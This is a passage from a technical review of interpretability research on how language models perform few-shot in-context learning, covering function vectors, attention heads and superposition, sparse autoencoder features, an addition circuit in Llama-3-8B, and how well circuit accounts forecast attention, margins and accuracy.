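Attention weights depend on the whole prompt, and hiding the other examples changes them, so this result isn't inevitable even though an attention head's output is already a weighted sum of value vectors. Entang Wang and colleagues also required one set of weights to fit many prompts, rather than adjusting the weights to each one.

In Gemma-2-2B, the rebuilt vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the actual vectors and accounted for at least 87.5% of their variation (R² ≥ 0.875). Inserting the rebuilt vectors into prompts without examples recovered most of the accuracy that the actual vectors gave.

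Only part of the high fit comes from using the correct examples. When the researchers combined example vectors from the wrong prompts, the cosine similarity was often still 0.80–0.85 and R² 0.70–0.80, because all prompts for a task share much of the same vector. When they scrambled the directions of the example vectors, the fit fell to almost nothing.

The fit is also weaker with more examples. In a preliminary test with 20 examples per prompt, on two tasks and two models, R² ranged from 0.69 to 0.90. The lowest value was for capitals in Gemma-2-9B, where the rebuilt vector still worked slightly better than the actual one, so a poorer geometric fit doesn't always mean a weaker effect. For the past tense in the same model, the rebuilt vector gave only 82% of the actual vector's accuracy.

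The weights depend on how the examples affect one another. When the examples couldn't exchange information, the weights for prompts with five capitals rose steadily from 0.16 for the first example to 0.31 for the last. In the normal model, the second example had the largest weight, 0.36, and the last had only 0.18.

The change was greater when some examples were ambiguous. In some past-tense prompts, the second and fourth examples used clear verbs such as "make", and the other three used verbs that don't change, such as "let". The five weights were 0.21, 0.39, 0.07, 0.50 and −0.01, so the two clear examples supplied most of the vector.

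To find out how the examples influence one another, the researchers swapped parts of the attention mechanism between the normal model and one in which examples couldn't interact. On ambiguous prompts, taking the queries and keys, which set the attention weights, from the normal model made the function vector noticeably better in 146 of 180 combinations of model, task and prompt design, compared with 56 when they took the values. Examples therefore mainly change how much attention other examples receive.

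A new example also changes the weights of the examples already in the prompt, so it doesn't add a fixed amount to the vector. The sum describes how the selected heads form the vector, and Entang Wang and colleagues don't rule out nonlinear effects when later layers turn the vector into an answer.

### Telling weak heads from noise

When single heads have very small effects, some will seem important by chance. If none of the 640 heads that Gao and Gao tested in the upper layers of Qwen3-4B had any effect, about 32 (5%) would still have a 95% interval that excludes zero. Half of these would look like readers and half like opposing heads.

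The 89 readers and 56 opposing heads are far more than expected by chance. In the 8-billion-parameter model, however, the 32 opposing heads are only twice as many as expected. The number of false positives can also vary widely because every head is tested on the same prompts, so an unusual set of sentences can affect many results at once.

A strict correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests. For 640 heads, this requires an effect of about four standard errors instead of two, which would exclude many heads with real but weak effects. Han-yu Wang used a more lenient method, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the heads by p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the head had no effect. It then finds the last rank k at which

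p(k) ≤ q · k / (number of heads tested)

and accepts all heads up to that rank. The value q limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted heads. With q = 0.10, as in Wang's study, a list of 100 heads should contain no more than about ten false positives on average. The 12 to 23 heads that passed for each combination of model and rules should include about one or two at most.

Even after correction, luck tends to inflate the measured effects of top-ranked heads. This is another reason to test those heads on new prompts, as both studies did. In one search of Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao found four heads that didn't fit the description of reader heads. On new prompts with rare-word labels, removing these four lowered the margin by 0.25 nats, while removing four random heads raised it by 0.03 nats.

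Testing a group of heads on new prompts can confirm that the group matters without confirming that each head does. If ten of twenty selected heads have real effects and the other ten have none, the group will still pass. The study would then measure the total effect correctly but overcount the heads that contribute to it, which matters when the claim is about how widely the model spreads a task.

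The opposite error is to miss real but small effects. Suppose removing a head lowers the margin by 0.01 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats between prompts. With 144 prompts, the 95% interval extends about 0.016 nats on either side of the estimate, so it will usually include zero and the effect will be missed. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many prompts.

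The lower layers of Qwen3-4B may contain many weak heads. Gao and Gao individually removed each of the 640 heads in layers 0 to 19 at the final arrow, and 636 of them changed the margin by less than 0.02 nats. Removing the other four at once lowered the margin by 0.06 nats on rare-word labels, but removing every head in these layers outside the named circuit lowered it by 0.29 nats. Gao and Gao attribute this larger drop to hundreds of tiny effects, which they could detect as a group but couldn't assign to particular heads.

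## Does the task look less spread out when heads are not the unit?

Counting heads can mislead because it treats each head as one working part. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), small models with two, three and four heads all learned to add five-digit numbers. With three heads, each head had its own attention pattern. With two, a single head attended to several pairs of tokens and seemed to do several jobs. With four, two heads had the same pattern and removing either one raised the loss, so they seemed to split a single job. The task was the same each time, so the number of heads per job depended on how many heads the model had.

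If large models do the same, counting heads can make a task look too spread out when twenty heads share one operation, and too concentrated when one head performs five operations.

### Attention superposition

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "attention unit" for a single operation that moves one kind of information between certain tokens. Its hypothesis of attention superposition is that a unit can extend over several heads, and a head can contain parts of several units. The name "superposition" comes from a similar idea about neurons, which seem to represent more features than a layer has dimensions.

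Some of the evidence comes from earlier work. Successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", also copy words and complete acronyms. An attempt to interpret every head in GPT-2 failed for more than 90% of them. Researchers have also built an artificial example in which two heads hold five known units.

Superposition would make ablation results harder to interpret. Suppose two heads each carry half of a unit that copies names and half of a unit that completes acronyms. Removing either head would weaken both behaviours. An ablation study of name copying would therefore find two heads involved, even though together they perform a single copying operation.

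He and colleagues tried to separate the units by training a replacement for each attention layer, which they call low-rank sparse attention. The replacement has far more heads than the original, but each can write along only one direction. At position i, a unit computes one number

z(i) = sum of A(i,j) · v(j) over all positions j up to i

where A(i,j) is its attention weight and v(j) is the number it reads at position j. It then adds z(i) times its fixed direction to the output. The replacement learns to reproduce the original layer's output while using only the units with the largest values of z at each token.

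| | Pythia 160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Units per layer | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Units active at each token | 64 | 128 |

Each unit is simpler than a head, but the replacement uses more units at every token than the original layer has heads. Using finer units can therefore make the parts easier to understand without reducing their number.

Induction shows both kinds of superposition. In Pythia 160M, separate units perform induction for last names, abbreviations and Italian text, so "induction" covers many narrower operations. Another unit performs induction only for the word "you", and it is split almost equally between two original heads in the same layer, both of which show induction behaviour. Yet induction as a whole looks concentrated in this model. When He and colleagues measured each head's contribution to induction, the strongest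 scored 4.00 and the next strongest 0.89.

To find out how often units extend over several heads, they counted the original heads needed to account for 90% of each unit's output. In the paper's appendix, they report that about half of the units in Pythia 160M needed only one head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three and an eighth needed more. In the main text, they put the share of units that extend over several heads at only about 25% and don't explain the difference.

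The replacement also left 11–12% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained in one set of tests, and most of the trained units were never active. Units in the same group share queries and keys, so they aren't fully independent. Because the method treats each layer separately, it would count an operation that spans four layers as at least four units.

In *Progress on Attention*, an informal report from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found signs that operations extend over layers. They trained sparse autoencoders on an 18-layer model. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation as a sum of a few features, each with its own direction, chosen from a large learned dictionary. An autoencoder that covered the heads of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders, one for each layer, with the same error.

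Jermyn and colleagues also tested superposition within a layer. They trained 100,000 features that could each combine the attention patterns of several heads, then compared them with features restricted to one head. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and its features were harder to interpret. Features for induction, however, relied mainly on heads already known to be induction heads, and several features often used nearly the same combination of heads. They caution that all these results are preliminary.

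Most of these methods take the original attention pattern as given, or don't explain why a head attends where it does. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), also from Anthropic, address this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* by expressing attention patterns in terms of features. If each position's state is a sum of features, the dot product of a query and a key is a sum over pairs of features, one from the query's position and one from the key's. On a few-shot prompt, one such pair might be "the new sentence is a complaint" and "this label follows a complaint". The researchers add these interactions to attribution graphs, which trace how features lead to an answer. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include the attention units from He and colleagues' method.

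### Adding a number with three heads

The strongest evidence for a compact account of a few-shot task comes from a study of addition. Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, gave Llama-3-8B-instruct five examples in which the output was always the input plus a hidden number k, from 1 to 30. For k = 17, the prompt might be:

5→22#31→48#60→77#12→29#44→61#23→

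The right answer is 40. The query, 23, gives no clue to the rule, whereas a country's name already suggests that the answer could be a capital. The model got 87% of these prompts right.

Hu and colleagues looked for heads whose outputs could make the model add k without any examples. They gave each of the 1,024 heads a weight between 0 and 1 and built a function vector from the weighted sum of the heads' average outputs for that k. They then adjusted the weights by gradient descent to minimise

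average error on queries without examples + 0.05 · (sum of all weights)

The second term penalises using many heads. At the end, 33 heads had weights above 0.2 and all the others were below 0.01. The plain sum of these 33 heads' outputs gave 85% accuracy. The 33 heads that scored highest on Todd and colleagues' measure gave only 31%, although 13 heads were on both lists. Choosing heads together, rather than one at a time, can therefore give much higher accuracy.

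Many of the 33 heads might contribute only something general, such as "answer with a number". To find the heads that carry k itself, Hu and colleagues replaced some heads' outputs with averages over all 30 values of k. Averaging keeps what the outputs have in common and removes what distinguishes adding 17 from adding 18.

| What still carries k in the function vector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 33 heads | 85% |
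| 11 heads in layers 13 and 15 | 83% |
| Three heads | 79% |
| Three heads, reduced to six dimensions each | 76% |
| Two heads | 61% |
| One head | 21% |

A single head did badly mainly because its output was too weak. When the researchers multiplied the best head's output by six, that head alone reached 85%. With their outputs multiplied by five, the second head reached 83% and the third 66%, each on its own. No other head in these two layers exceeded 19% at any strength. So each of the two best heads encodes almost everything about k, and the model adds their outputs to get a strong enough signal.

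### How six dimensions encode the number

Each head's output has 128 dimensions before the model maps it into the residual stream. Hu and colleagues took a head's 30 average outputs, one for each k, and found that six directions accounted for 97% of the variation among them. They rotated these six directions so that the coordinate along each one followed a wave as k increased, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50.

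A wave with period 10 has the same value for 7, 17 and 27, so it can encode the last digit but not the tens digit. The waves with longer periods separate these three numbers. The table illustrates this with plain cosines and one sine, but the waves in the model have their own starting points and sizes.

| Wave | k = 7 | k = 17 | k = 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Period 5 | −0.81 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
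| Period 10, cosine | −0.31 | −0.31 | −0.31 |
| Period 10, sine | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.95 |
| Period 25 | −0.19 | −0.43 | 0.88 |
| Period 50 | 0.64 | −0.54 | −0.97 |

In the example prompt, the first four values give the later layers the last digit of k, which is 7, and the last two identify k as 17 rather than 7 or 27. The later layers still have to add 17 to 23.

Interventions supported this reading. When Hu and colleagues kept only the four directions with short periods, the model usually got the last digit right even when the whole answer was wrong. When they removed those four, it often got the last digit wrong, and these mistakes accounted for nearly all of its wrong answers. The evidence was slightly weaker for the third head. Removing the direction with period 2 made little difference, perhaps because a random guess between odd and even is right half the time.

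The heads collect k mainly from the outputs in the examples. The state at the token "22" already contains the difference between 22 and 5. Hu and colleagues checked this with prompts whose examples used different values of k, and the state at each output token still contained the difference for its own example.

When all five examples agree on k, the errors in their signals tend to go in opposite directions. For the strongest head, the negative correlations between pairs of examples added up to about −2.0 and the positive ones to 0.3. If the five signals vary equally, their total would vary a little over half as much as it would with independent errors. Hu and colleagues call this self-correction, in which later examples compensate for mistakes in earlier ones. Changing the signal at one example and measuring the later ones would test this more directly than the correlations do.

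### What the three heads leave out

The vector built from three heads also includes the average outputs of the other 30. Three is therefore how many heads distinguish one k from another, not how many the model needs to answer with a sensible number.

The model also doesn't depend entirely on these three heads when it has examples. Replacing their outputs with averages over all k lowered accuracy on five-example prompts from 87% to 43%, whereas removing three of the other selected heads at random usually left it at 86% or more. But 43% is still far above the roughly 3% that a model with no information about k would get by guessing among 30 values. Other heads must supply enough information for the remaining correct answers, either normally or to compensate for the loss. The search favours small sets that can induce the task, so it could easily miss heads that duplicate the same information.

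The six dimensions are also less striking than they look. Thirty average outputs can vary in at most 29 directions, so six should be compared with 29, not 128. The tasks differ only in a single number. Unrelated tasks, such as antonyms, capitals and translation, would probably need more dimensions because they don't differ by a single quantity.

Results in other models depend strongly on the model family.

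| Model | Five examples in the prompt | Vector from selected heads | Vector with k from three heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 87% | 85% (33 heads) | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-instruct | 50% | 62% (about 30) | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 75% (about 30) | 70% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 91% | 34% (210) | 29% |

In the two smaller Llama models, the vector worked better than the examples it came from. In Qwen-2.5-7B, even 210 heads recovered just over a third of the model's accuracy, although weighting every head separately raised this to 61%. Only one of its three best heads showed the periodic code. Hu and colleagues suspect this is because Qwen splits numbers into single digits, while Llama has a single token for every number below 100. Splitting the answer this way may also make a vector at one position less effective, so the low accuracy doesn't necessarily mean Qwen spreads k over hundreds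 of heads.

Ordinary addition, with both numbers in the prompt, seems to use a similar code. In GPT-J, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) finds that patching 20 of the 448 heads restores more than 80% of the effect of patching them all. Every head's output fits a helix (a curve built from waves of this kind) in the two numbers and their sum. Twenty heads is more than three, but one type of formula describes their outputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues found a different code for addition. Three attention units together identify the first number in "36 + 62". One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, one for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 activates all three.

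### Features that detect and execute a task

Sparse autoencoder features can also replace heads as the unit for a whole few-shot circuit. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) did this for the 18-layer Gemma-1 2B, using tasks from Todd and colleagues.

The researchers first passed task vectors through an autoencoder. Each vector produced more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the rebuilt vector worked less well. They therefore adjusted the features' weights to improve the answers on prompts without examples, while penalising the use of many features. This removed about 70% of the active features and kept the vector's effect.

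The paper calls some of the remaining features task-executing. One of these is active on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the antonym. On few-shot prompts, 90% of these features' total activity was on the arrows. Adding a single feature to a prompt without examples usually improved one task without affecting unrelated tasks. Translation tasks were an exception, because they shared a general feature and needed another to specify the language.

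Kharlapenko and colleagues searched for further parts of the circuit and found task-detecting features, which become active once an example has been completed. 97% of their activity was on output words. On the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", the detecting features would be active at "cold" and "small", and the executing features at the arrows. When the team removed the detecting features for a task but kept the attention patterns fixed, the matching executing features became much less active. This link was weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning verbs into gerunds.

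This account is much clearer than a list of heads, but it is still long. Circuits of 500 nodes reached an average faithfulness of 0.6, using the formula that subtracts the score when no nodes are kept. A node is one feature at one type of token, such as all the arrows, so 500 nodes can represent many more individual activations. The count also covers only layers 10 to 17, because the researchers left the earlier layers intact.

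When the test covered only layers 11 and 12, an average of 10 to 60 nodes were enough for the same score. So few were enough because the rest of the model ran as usual, which left the circuit less to reproduce, not because the task becomes simpler in those layers.

Removing features was also less effective than in earlier work with smaller models, where disabling tens of features was enough to damage a behaviour. Kharlapenko and colleagues had to disable several hundred. They often saw several detecting or executing features compete for the same task. A few of these features may be enough to explain what the model is doing, even though many others do similar work.

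### One trained vector and the heads that use it

Training a task vector avoids having to choose heads or features. Yang and colleagues trained such vectors for Llama 3.1 8B, and at every layer their average accuracy over seven tasks was higher than that of extracted task vectors or function vectors. In early layers, the trained vectors matched or exceeded the model's accuracy with eight examples in the prompt.

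A trained vector has one number for each dimension of the residual stream, or 4,096 in models of this type. It classified film reviews with 92.9% accuracy. LoRA, a common method that trains small changes to the model's weights, reached 91.6% with twice as many trained numbers.

The later layers still have to use the vector, θ, and they do so mainly through attention heads. A head can respond to θ by changing where it attends or by copying part of θ onward. Yang and colleagues found that the second route matters most. If a head places a share c of its attention on the position that holds θ, it adds roughly

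c · W θ

to the stream, where W is the matrix that turns what the head reads into what it writes. A small subset of heads has the largest influence on the result.

Because the later layers transform θ almost linearly, a single matrix M can approximate their combined effect. In the linear range, adding half the vector should have about half the effect on the logits, and adding two vectors should have about the sum of their effects. M summarises the contributions of all the later components, however many there are, so the effect can have a simple description even if many heads contribute to it.

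### Describing many heads by one direction

Something similar is possible for a population of heads. If head i writes a(i), we can split its output into a part along a shared direction u and a remainder r(i):

a(i) = s(i) · u + r(i)

If twenty heads each write 0.1 units along u, their contributions add up to 2 units. Suppose each head also writes 0.3 units in unrelated directions. These remainders mostly point different ways, so their sum has a length of only about 1.3 units (0.3 × √20), spread over thousands of dimensions. A later head that reads only u receives a clear signal, even though most of what each head writes is unrelated to u.

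Gao and Gao found that the key-writing heads in Qwen3-4B seem to write the class of an example along one direction per task. A complaint moves the label token's state one way along this direction, and a compliment moves it the other way. On new prompts, the sign of this movement matched the class at least 95% of the time, whichever label followed the sentence. One number at each label token is therefore enough to record the class.

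The identity of the label also looks more concentrated when the unit is a set of values that several heads share. In Qwen3-4B, each group of four heads shares one set of keys and values. When Gao and Gao swapped "foo" and "bar", the 72 sets of values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 carried 86% of the swap's effect. Three of the sets carried about half of it, and one carried a quarter. Much of the information that the readers copy therefore comes from three sets of values, which only twelve heads use.

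Directions chosen from the data need to be compared with random subspaces of the same dimension, because removing anything from the residual stream can change the answer, and a larger subspace contains more by default. On average, a random r-dimensional subspace holds r/d of a d-dimensional vector's squared length. In a head with 128 dimensions, a random six-dimensional subspace would therefore keep about 5% of the squared length, and a 64-dimensional one would keep half. Finding that 64 dimensions preserve most of a task would thus be weak evidence of where the task is. Gao and Gao report that the directions they used to describe populations matter more than random subspaces of equal size.

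Beating a random subspace is weak evidence, though. Activity in the residual stream is usually spread very unevenly across directions, so a random subspace may miss nearly everything the model is using, and any direction with a lot of activity could beat it. A stricter control would use directions that carry as much activity but belong to a different task. Like a list of heads, a direction also needs testing on new prompts. Hu and colleagues chose six dimensions to account for as much of the variation in their heads as possible, so the 76% accuracy after reducing the heads to those dimensions is better evidence than the 97% of variation the dimensions account for.

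### Three claims in the word "circuit"

The word "circuit" can suggest that a mechanism is sparse, localisable and modular. Sparse means few parts matter. Localisable means those parts are in identifiable places, such as certain heads or layers. Modular means they do one job and can be removed without disturbing other jobs. A mechanism can have any of these properties without the rest, but people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all three.

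The key-writing heads are sparse if we count directions but not if we count heads, and it is hard to determine which heads belong on the list. Kharlapenko and colleagues' circuits have hundreds of nodes but are fairly modular. When the researchers removed the most important nodes for one task until its faithfulness fell to 0.3, other tasks were hardly affected, except closely related ones such as different kinds of translation.

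The three heads for addition are sparse and localisable, but it is unclear whether they are modular. Heads can behave very differently on broad data than on a specific dataset, according to a 2026 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that introduces a tool for inspecting attention heads. Hu and colleagues chose prompts in which only k varied, which makes the code for k easy to see but hides anything else these heads do. Removing the three heads while the model performs other few-shot tasks or reads ordinary text would show whether they are specialised for addition.

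## What have these accounts predicted in numbers?

A short description of a mechanism is more useful if it can predict a result that nobody has measured. To make a numerical prediction, researchers fix the constants in their account using one set of prompts, then use them to calculate the size of an effect on another set. They compare the prediction's error with that of a simple baseline.

The baseline matters because some results are easy to predict. Suppose a model's average margin is 0.90 nats with twelve examples, and an account of its circuit predicts 1.20 nats with eighteen. If the measured margin is 0.95 nats, the account correctly predicted a rise but was off by 0.25 nats. Predicting no change would have been off by only 0.05 nats.

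Dong and colleagues' theory implies that an inserted vector can convey only one direction of a task, so it should succeed on about half of the queries when a prompt mixes both directions. Halving the vector's average accuracy on the separate directions gives 48% for letter case (55% measured), 48% for gerunds (41%), 42% for plurals (51%), 38% for Italian (47%) and 39% for French (35%). The average error is about 7 percentage points, which is a good match without any adjustable constants. However, the calculation was made after the experiment, so only new tasks could test it as a forecast.

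### A formula for attention to matching labels

The clearest numerical forecast concerns the readers, the heads that attend to labels whose examples match the new sentence. An attention head turns the score of each position into a positive weight by taking its exponential, then divides by the total. Gao and Gao assume that all matching labels get the same score and that all other labels share a different one. If each non-matching label has a weight of 1, the share of attention on the matching labels is

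m = n·a / (n·a + (N − n) + c)

Here N is the number of labels in the prompt and n is the number that match. The constant a is the weight of a matching label, and c is the combined weight of all other positions, including the first token. The original formula splits c into two constants, but only their sum affects m.

For a hypothetical reader with a = 9 and c = 12, a prompt with twelve examples in two classes has six matching labels, so m = 54/(54 + 6 + 12) = 0.75. With six classes, only two labels match, and m = 18/(18 + 10 + 12) = 0.45. The strongest readers in Qwen3-4B behaved similarly, placing 0.6 to 0.8 of their attention on the matching labels with two classes and about 0.45 with six.

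Given its assumptions, the formula follows from the definition of attention. It held to within rounding error in the three-layer model whose weights Gao and Gao set by hand. A test on a trained model would need to check whether a and c stay the same when the prompt changes.

The formula's constants were fitted for each head on prompts with twelve examples, divided equally among two, three, four or six classes. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured attention for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B and 124 of 125 in Llama-3.2-3B.

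As they point out, this is weak evidence. For each head, a curve with two adjustable constants only had to come close to four points. The limit of 0.1 is also loose, because the test included heads that placed as little as 0.03 of their attention on labels, and a forecast of zero would pass for such a head.

### One forecast that worked and one that failed

Gao and Gao then kept the same constants and forecast attention on prompts with only one example per class. With two classes, the forecast for the invented reader would be 9/(9 + 1 + 12) = 0.41. The median error was 0.07 in Qwen3-4B and 0.04 in Llama-3.2-3B, and the forecasts were within 0.1 for 69% and 83% of heads, respectively. They didn't compare the forecasts with a baseline.

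The success is surprising because no label repeats in these prompts. In Qwen3-4B, a repeated label produces a signal that makes readers attend less to the first token. Artificially adding this signal lowered the first token's score, relative to matching labels, by 1.75 to 3.65 nats in three strong readers. These prompts lack the signal, so c should be much larger than on the prompts used for fitting. If the first token supplies all of c in the invented reader, raising that token's score by 1.75 nats increases c from 12 to about 69 and cuts the forecast from 0.41 to 0.11.

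A median error could be low despite a few large misses of this kind, but strong readers generally followed the formula better than weak ones. It is unclear how the same constants can describe both kinds of prompt. Measuring c directly on prompts without repeated labels would help explain this.

The next test used eighteen examples, which gave three to nine labels per class. Gao and Gao decided beforehand that the median error should be below 0.07. It was 0.15 in Qwen3-4B and 0.13 in Llama-3.2-3B, and the forecast was too high for 92–94% of heads.

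The prediction went wrong because a reader's total attention to matching labels hardly grows when there are more of them. One reader placed 0.18 of its attention on six matching labels and 0.19 on nine. The first token's share also stays nearly constant, at 0.34 to 0.36 in the strongest Qwen readers and 0.42 to 0.45 in the strongest Llama readers. Extra matching labels therefore mostly take attention from the other matching labels. Gao and Gao describe this pattern but don't know what causes it.

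A constant share for the first token conflicts with the formula, even on the twelve-example prompts, because the formula requires the first token to lose attention when matching labels gain it. If all of c comes from the first token, the invented reader gives that token 0.17 of its attention with two classes and 0.30 with six. The formula still fit well because the constants a and c could compensate for the difference.

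A second formula shows why prompts of one length couldn't reveal the problem. Suppose a reader always places 0.1 of its attention on the first token and divides the other 0.9 among the labels, with five times as much for a matching label as for any other:

m = 0.9 · 5n / (5n + (N − n))

The table compares it with the first formula for the invented reader.

| Prompt | Matching labels | All labels | First formula | Second formula |
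|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve examples, two classes | 6 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Twelve examples, six classes | 2 | 12 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Eighteen examples, two classes | 9 | 18 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Eighteen examples, six classes | 3 | 18 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| One example per class, two classes | 1 | 2 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

The two formulas agree on every prompt with twelve labels, so more data from such prompts cannot show which is right. The second formula predicts the same attention for eighteen examples as for twelve if the number of classes is the same. This prediction is also the obvious baseline, and it would probably have beaten the first formula on the longer prompts. It would probably do worse on the shortest prompts, unless the first token's share could grow when no label repeats.

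A perfect forecast of attention wouldn't be enough to predict the answer. Calculating the margin from m also requires knowing how much each reader writes for a given amount of attention, how strongly the opposing heads counteract the readers, and how later heads and MLPs respond, none of which the formula includes. With one example per class, the formula forecast attention fairly well, but Qwen3-4B gave the right label only about 20% of the time.

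### The other predictions

Gao and Gao also made predictions about the margin, model size and further training. The table lists these predictions alongside the two attention forecasts. Effects on the margin are in nats, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Prediction | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The attention formula also works with one example per class | Median error 0.07 in Qwen3-4B, 0.04 in Llama-3.2-3B | Held |
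| Its median error stays below 0.07 with eighteen examples | 0.15 and 0.13 | Missed |
| Removing the seven largest direct contributors in the last six layers lowers the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 | Lowered by 0.16 (from a loss of 0.56 to a gain of 0.24) | Inconclusive |
| Removing late heads outside the circuit raises the margin when meaningful labels are swapped | Raised by 0.4 in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B | Held |
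| At most ten more heads in layers 28 to 35 matter for meaningful labels, and the rest have no net effect | 37 more heads mattered, and the rest did have an effect | Missed |
| Early heads that matter for rare-word labels attend to the labels | They attended mainly to the arrows or the new sentence | Missed |
| The margin with swapped labels rises with model size | −0.03, 0.14, 0.35 and 1.05 | Held |
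| This margin is negative in the 1.7-billion-parameter model | 0.14, with an interval that includes zero | Inconclusive |
| The margin with rare-word labels is below 0.3 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model | 0.62 | Missed |
| The total effect of opposing heads rises with model size | 0.8, 1.2, 3.8 and 3.3 | Missed |
| Adding the repeat signal has a clear effect at all four sizes | Clear at three; 0.25 (−0.14 to 0.62) in the 4-billion-parameter model | Missed |
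| Doubling the added signal has a larger effect at every size | No larger in the 8-billion-parameter model (1.10 against 1.11) | Missed |
| Instruction tuning strengthens the effect of word meaning but not of the examples | Both became about 2.5 times as large | Half right |
| Fine-tuning on prompts with many examples strengthens the opposing heads | Removing them raised the margin by 1.32, against 1.44 after fine-tuning on few examples | Missed |

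Only two of these predictions put a number on the margin. One was wrong, because the smallest model's margin with rare-word labels was more than twice the predicted maximum. The test of the other, about removing seven heads, was inconclusive because the interval includes both zero and the whole predicted range. The experiment used 144 prompts, and narrowing the interval to 0.1 nats on either side would take about sixteen times as many.

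The predictions that held were about attention or the direction of a change. Gao and Gao count the negative margin in the 1.7-billion-parameter model as a miss, but the interval doesn't rule out a small negative value.

We can't calculate a success rate from the table. The paper refers to an appendix for predictions written down before data collection, but that appendix lists measured effects instead. The text describes failed predictions in detail and may omit some that held. A dated list of predictions would make the record easier to judge.

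The opposing heads seem to correct a bias towards recent labels, which should matter more in long prompts. The researchers therefore expected training on long prompts to strengthen these heads more. In the fine-tuning test, they trained two versions of Qwen3-4B for 400 steps, one on prompts with many examples and the other on prompts with few. The opposing heads' effect was about the same in both versions, while the damage from removing the readers roughly tripled in both. It is therefore still unknown what training gives opposing heads their strength.

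Gao and Gao say that their account explains only in hindsight why the first six small models trained from scratch had no repeat signal. They then tested the explanation by changing the training data, and the signal appeared as expected. This result is better evidence than the explanation alone, but it concerns whether a signal exists, not how large its effect is.

### Correct signs without sizes

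*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* makes a simpler prediction. Han-yu Wang classified heads in the Pythia models as supporting or opposing on one set of prompts, then used these labels to predict whether removing each group would lower or raise the margin on a second set.

Both predicted directions were correct in all six combinations of model and rule family. This wouldn't happen if the roles only reflected noise in the first set of prompts. But the combinations share models and many heads, so they are weaker evidence than six independent tests. The forecast also covers only direction, not size.

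The scores of individual heads don't predict well how much removing a group of heads will change the margin. Each score is a percentage of the difference in margin between two prompts with different rules. In the 410-million-parameter model on the hierarchical rules, the scores of the eight supporting heads add up to 137%, and those of the six opposing heads add up to −59%. Removing the supporting group changed the margin by 0.25 nats, and removing the opposing group changed it by 0.29 nats. If the effects were proportional to the total scores, removing the supporting group would have changed the margin more than twice as much as removing the opposing group.

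The mismatch isn't surprising, because the scores measure only each head's direct effect on the output. Wang didn't propose adding the scores to predict group effects, but the comparison shows that knowing whether each head pushes toward or away from the correct answer isn't enough to estimate their combined effect.

### When the margin falls and accuracy rises

Even a correct forecast of the margin can mislead about accuracy. When Han-yu Wang set both groups of heads to zero in the smallest model on the modular rules, the average margin fell by 0.14 nats, but accuracy rose from 55.6% to 64.0%, which is 42 more right answers on 500 prompts. Five invented prompts show how this can happen.

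| Prompt | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | −1.2 | −1.0 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The model gives the right answer when the margin is positive, so it goes from two right answers to four. The average margin still falls by 0.14 nats because the first prompt's margin falls by more than the others' combined gain. That fall doesn't affect accuracy, since the model still answers the first prompt correctly.

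Margin and accuracy disagreed more often when Wang replaced the heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros. In all six settings, removing both groups this way lowered the margin by 0.17 to 0.34 nats but raised accuracy by 1.6 to 12.8 percentage points. On the modular rules, removing only the supporting heads also raised accuracy, by 4.0 to 8.8 points, so these heads would seem harmful if judged by accuracy alone.

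Part of the gain in accuracy from removing heads could come from pushing the model towards the more common label, even if it became no better at following the rule. On the modular rules, the label depends on whether the sum of two numbers is divisible by a hidden divisor. If all number pairs and all four divisors are equally common, the answer is "not divisible" about 71% of the time. A model that always gave the "not divisible" label would then score about 71%, while the intact models scored 54.6% to 56.2%. Reporting accuracy separately for each label would show whether removing heads pushed the model towards the common one.

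To forecast accuracy from a change in the margin, we need to know how the margins are distributed, not just their average. For example, if every margin rose by 0.2 nats, the gain in accuracy would be the share of prompts with margins between −0.2 and 0. A circuit account that predicts only the average change in margin can't predict that gain.

### Forecasts from averages and from behaviour

The test by Adler and colleagues comes closest to the full standard. It predicts how the average state of a common token, such as "was", changes from layer to layer, but it doesn't predict performance on a task. For each head, the researchers measured the average attention from each of the 1,000 most common tokens to each of the others. They started from the token embeddings and, at each layer, used these averages in place of the model's actual attention, added the resulting head outputs and applied the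 MLP.

This calculation has no fitted constants. For GPT-2 and Gemma-2 2B, the team measured the attention averages on one half of the documents and tested the predictions on the other half. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual states, after subtracting what all tokens have in common.

| Method | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.91 | 0.83 |
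| How often words occur near each other | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Each token processed alone | 0.80 | 0.69 |

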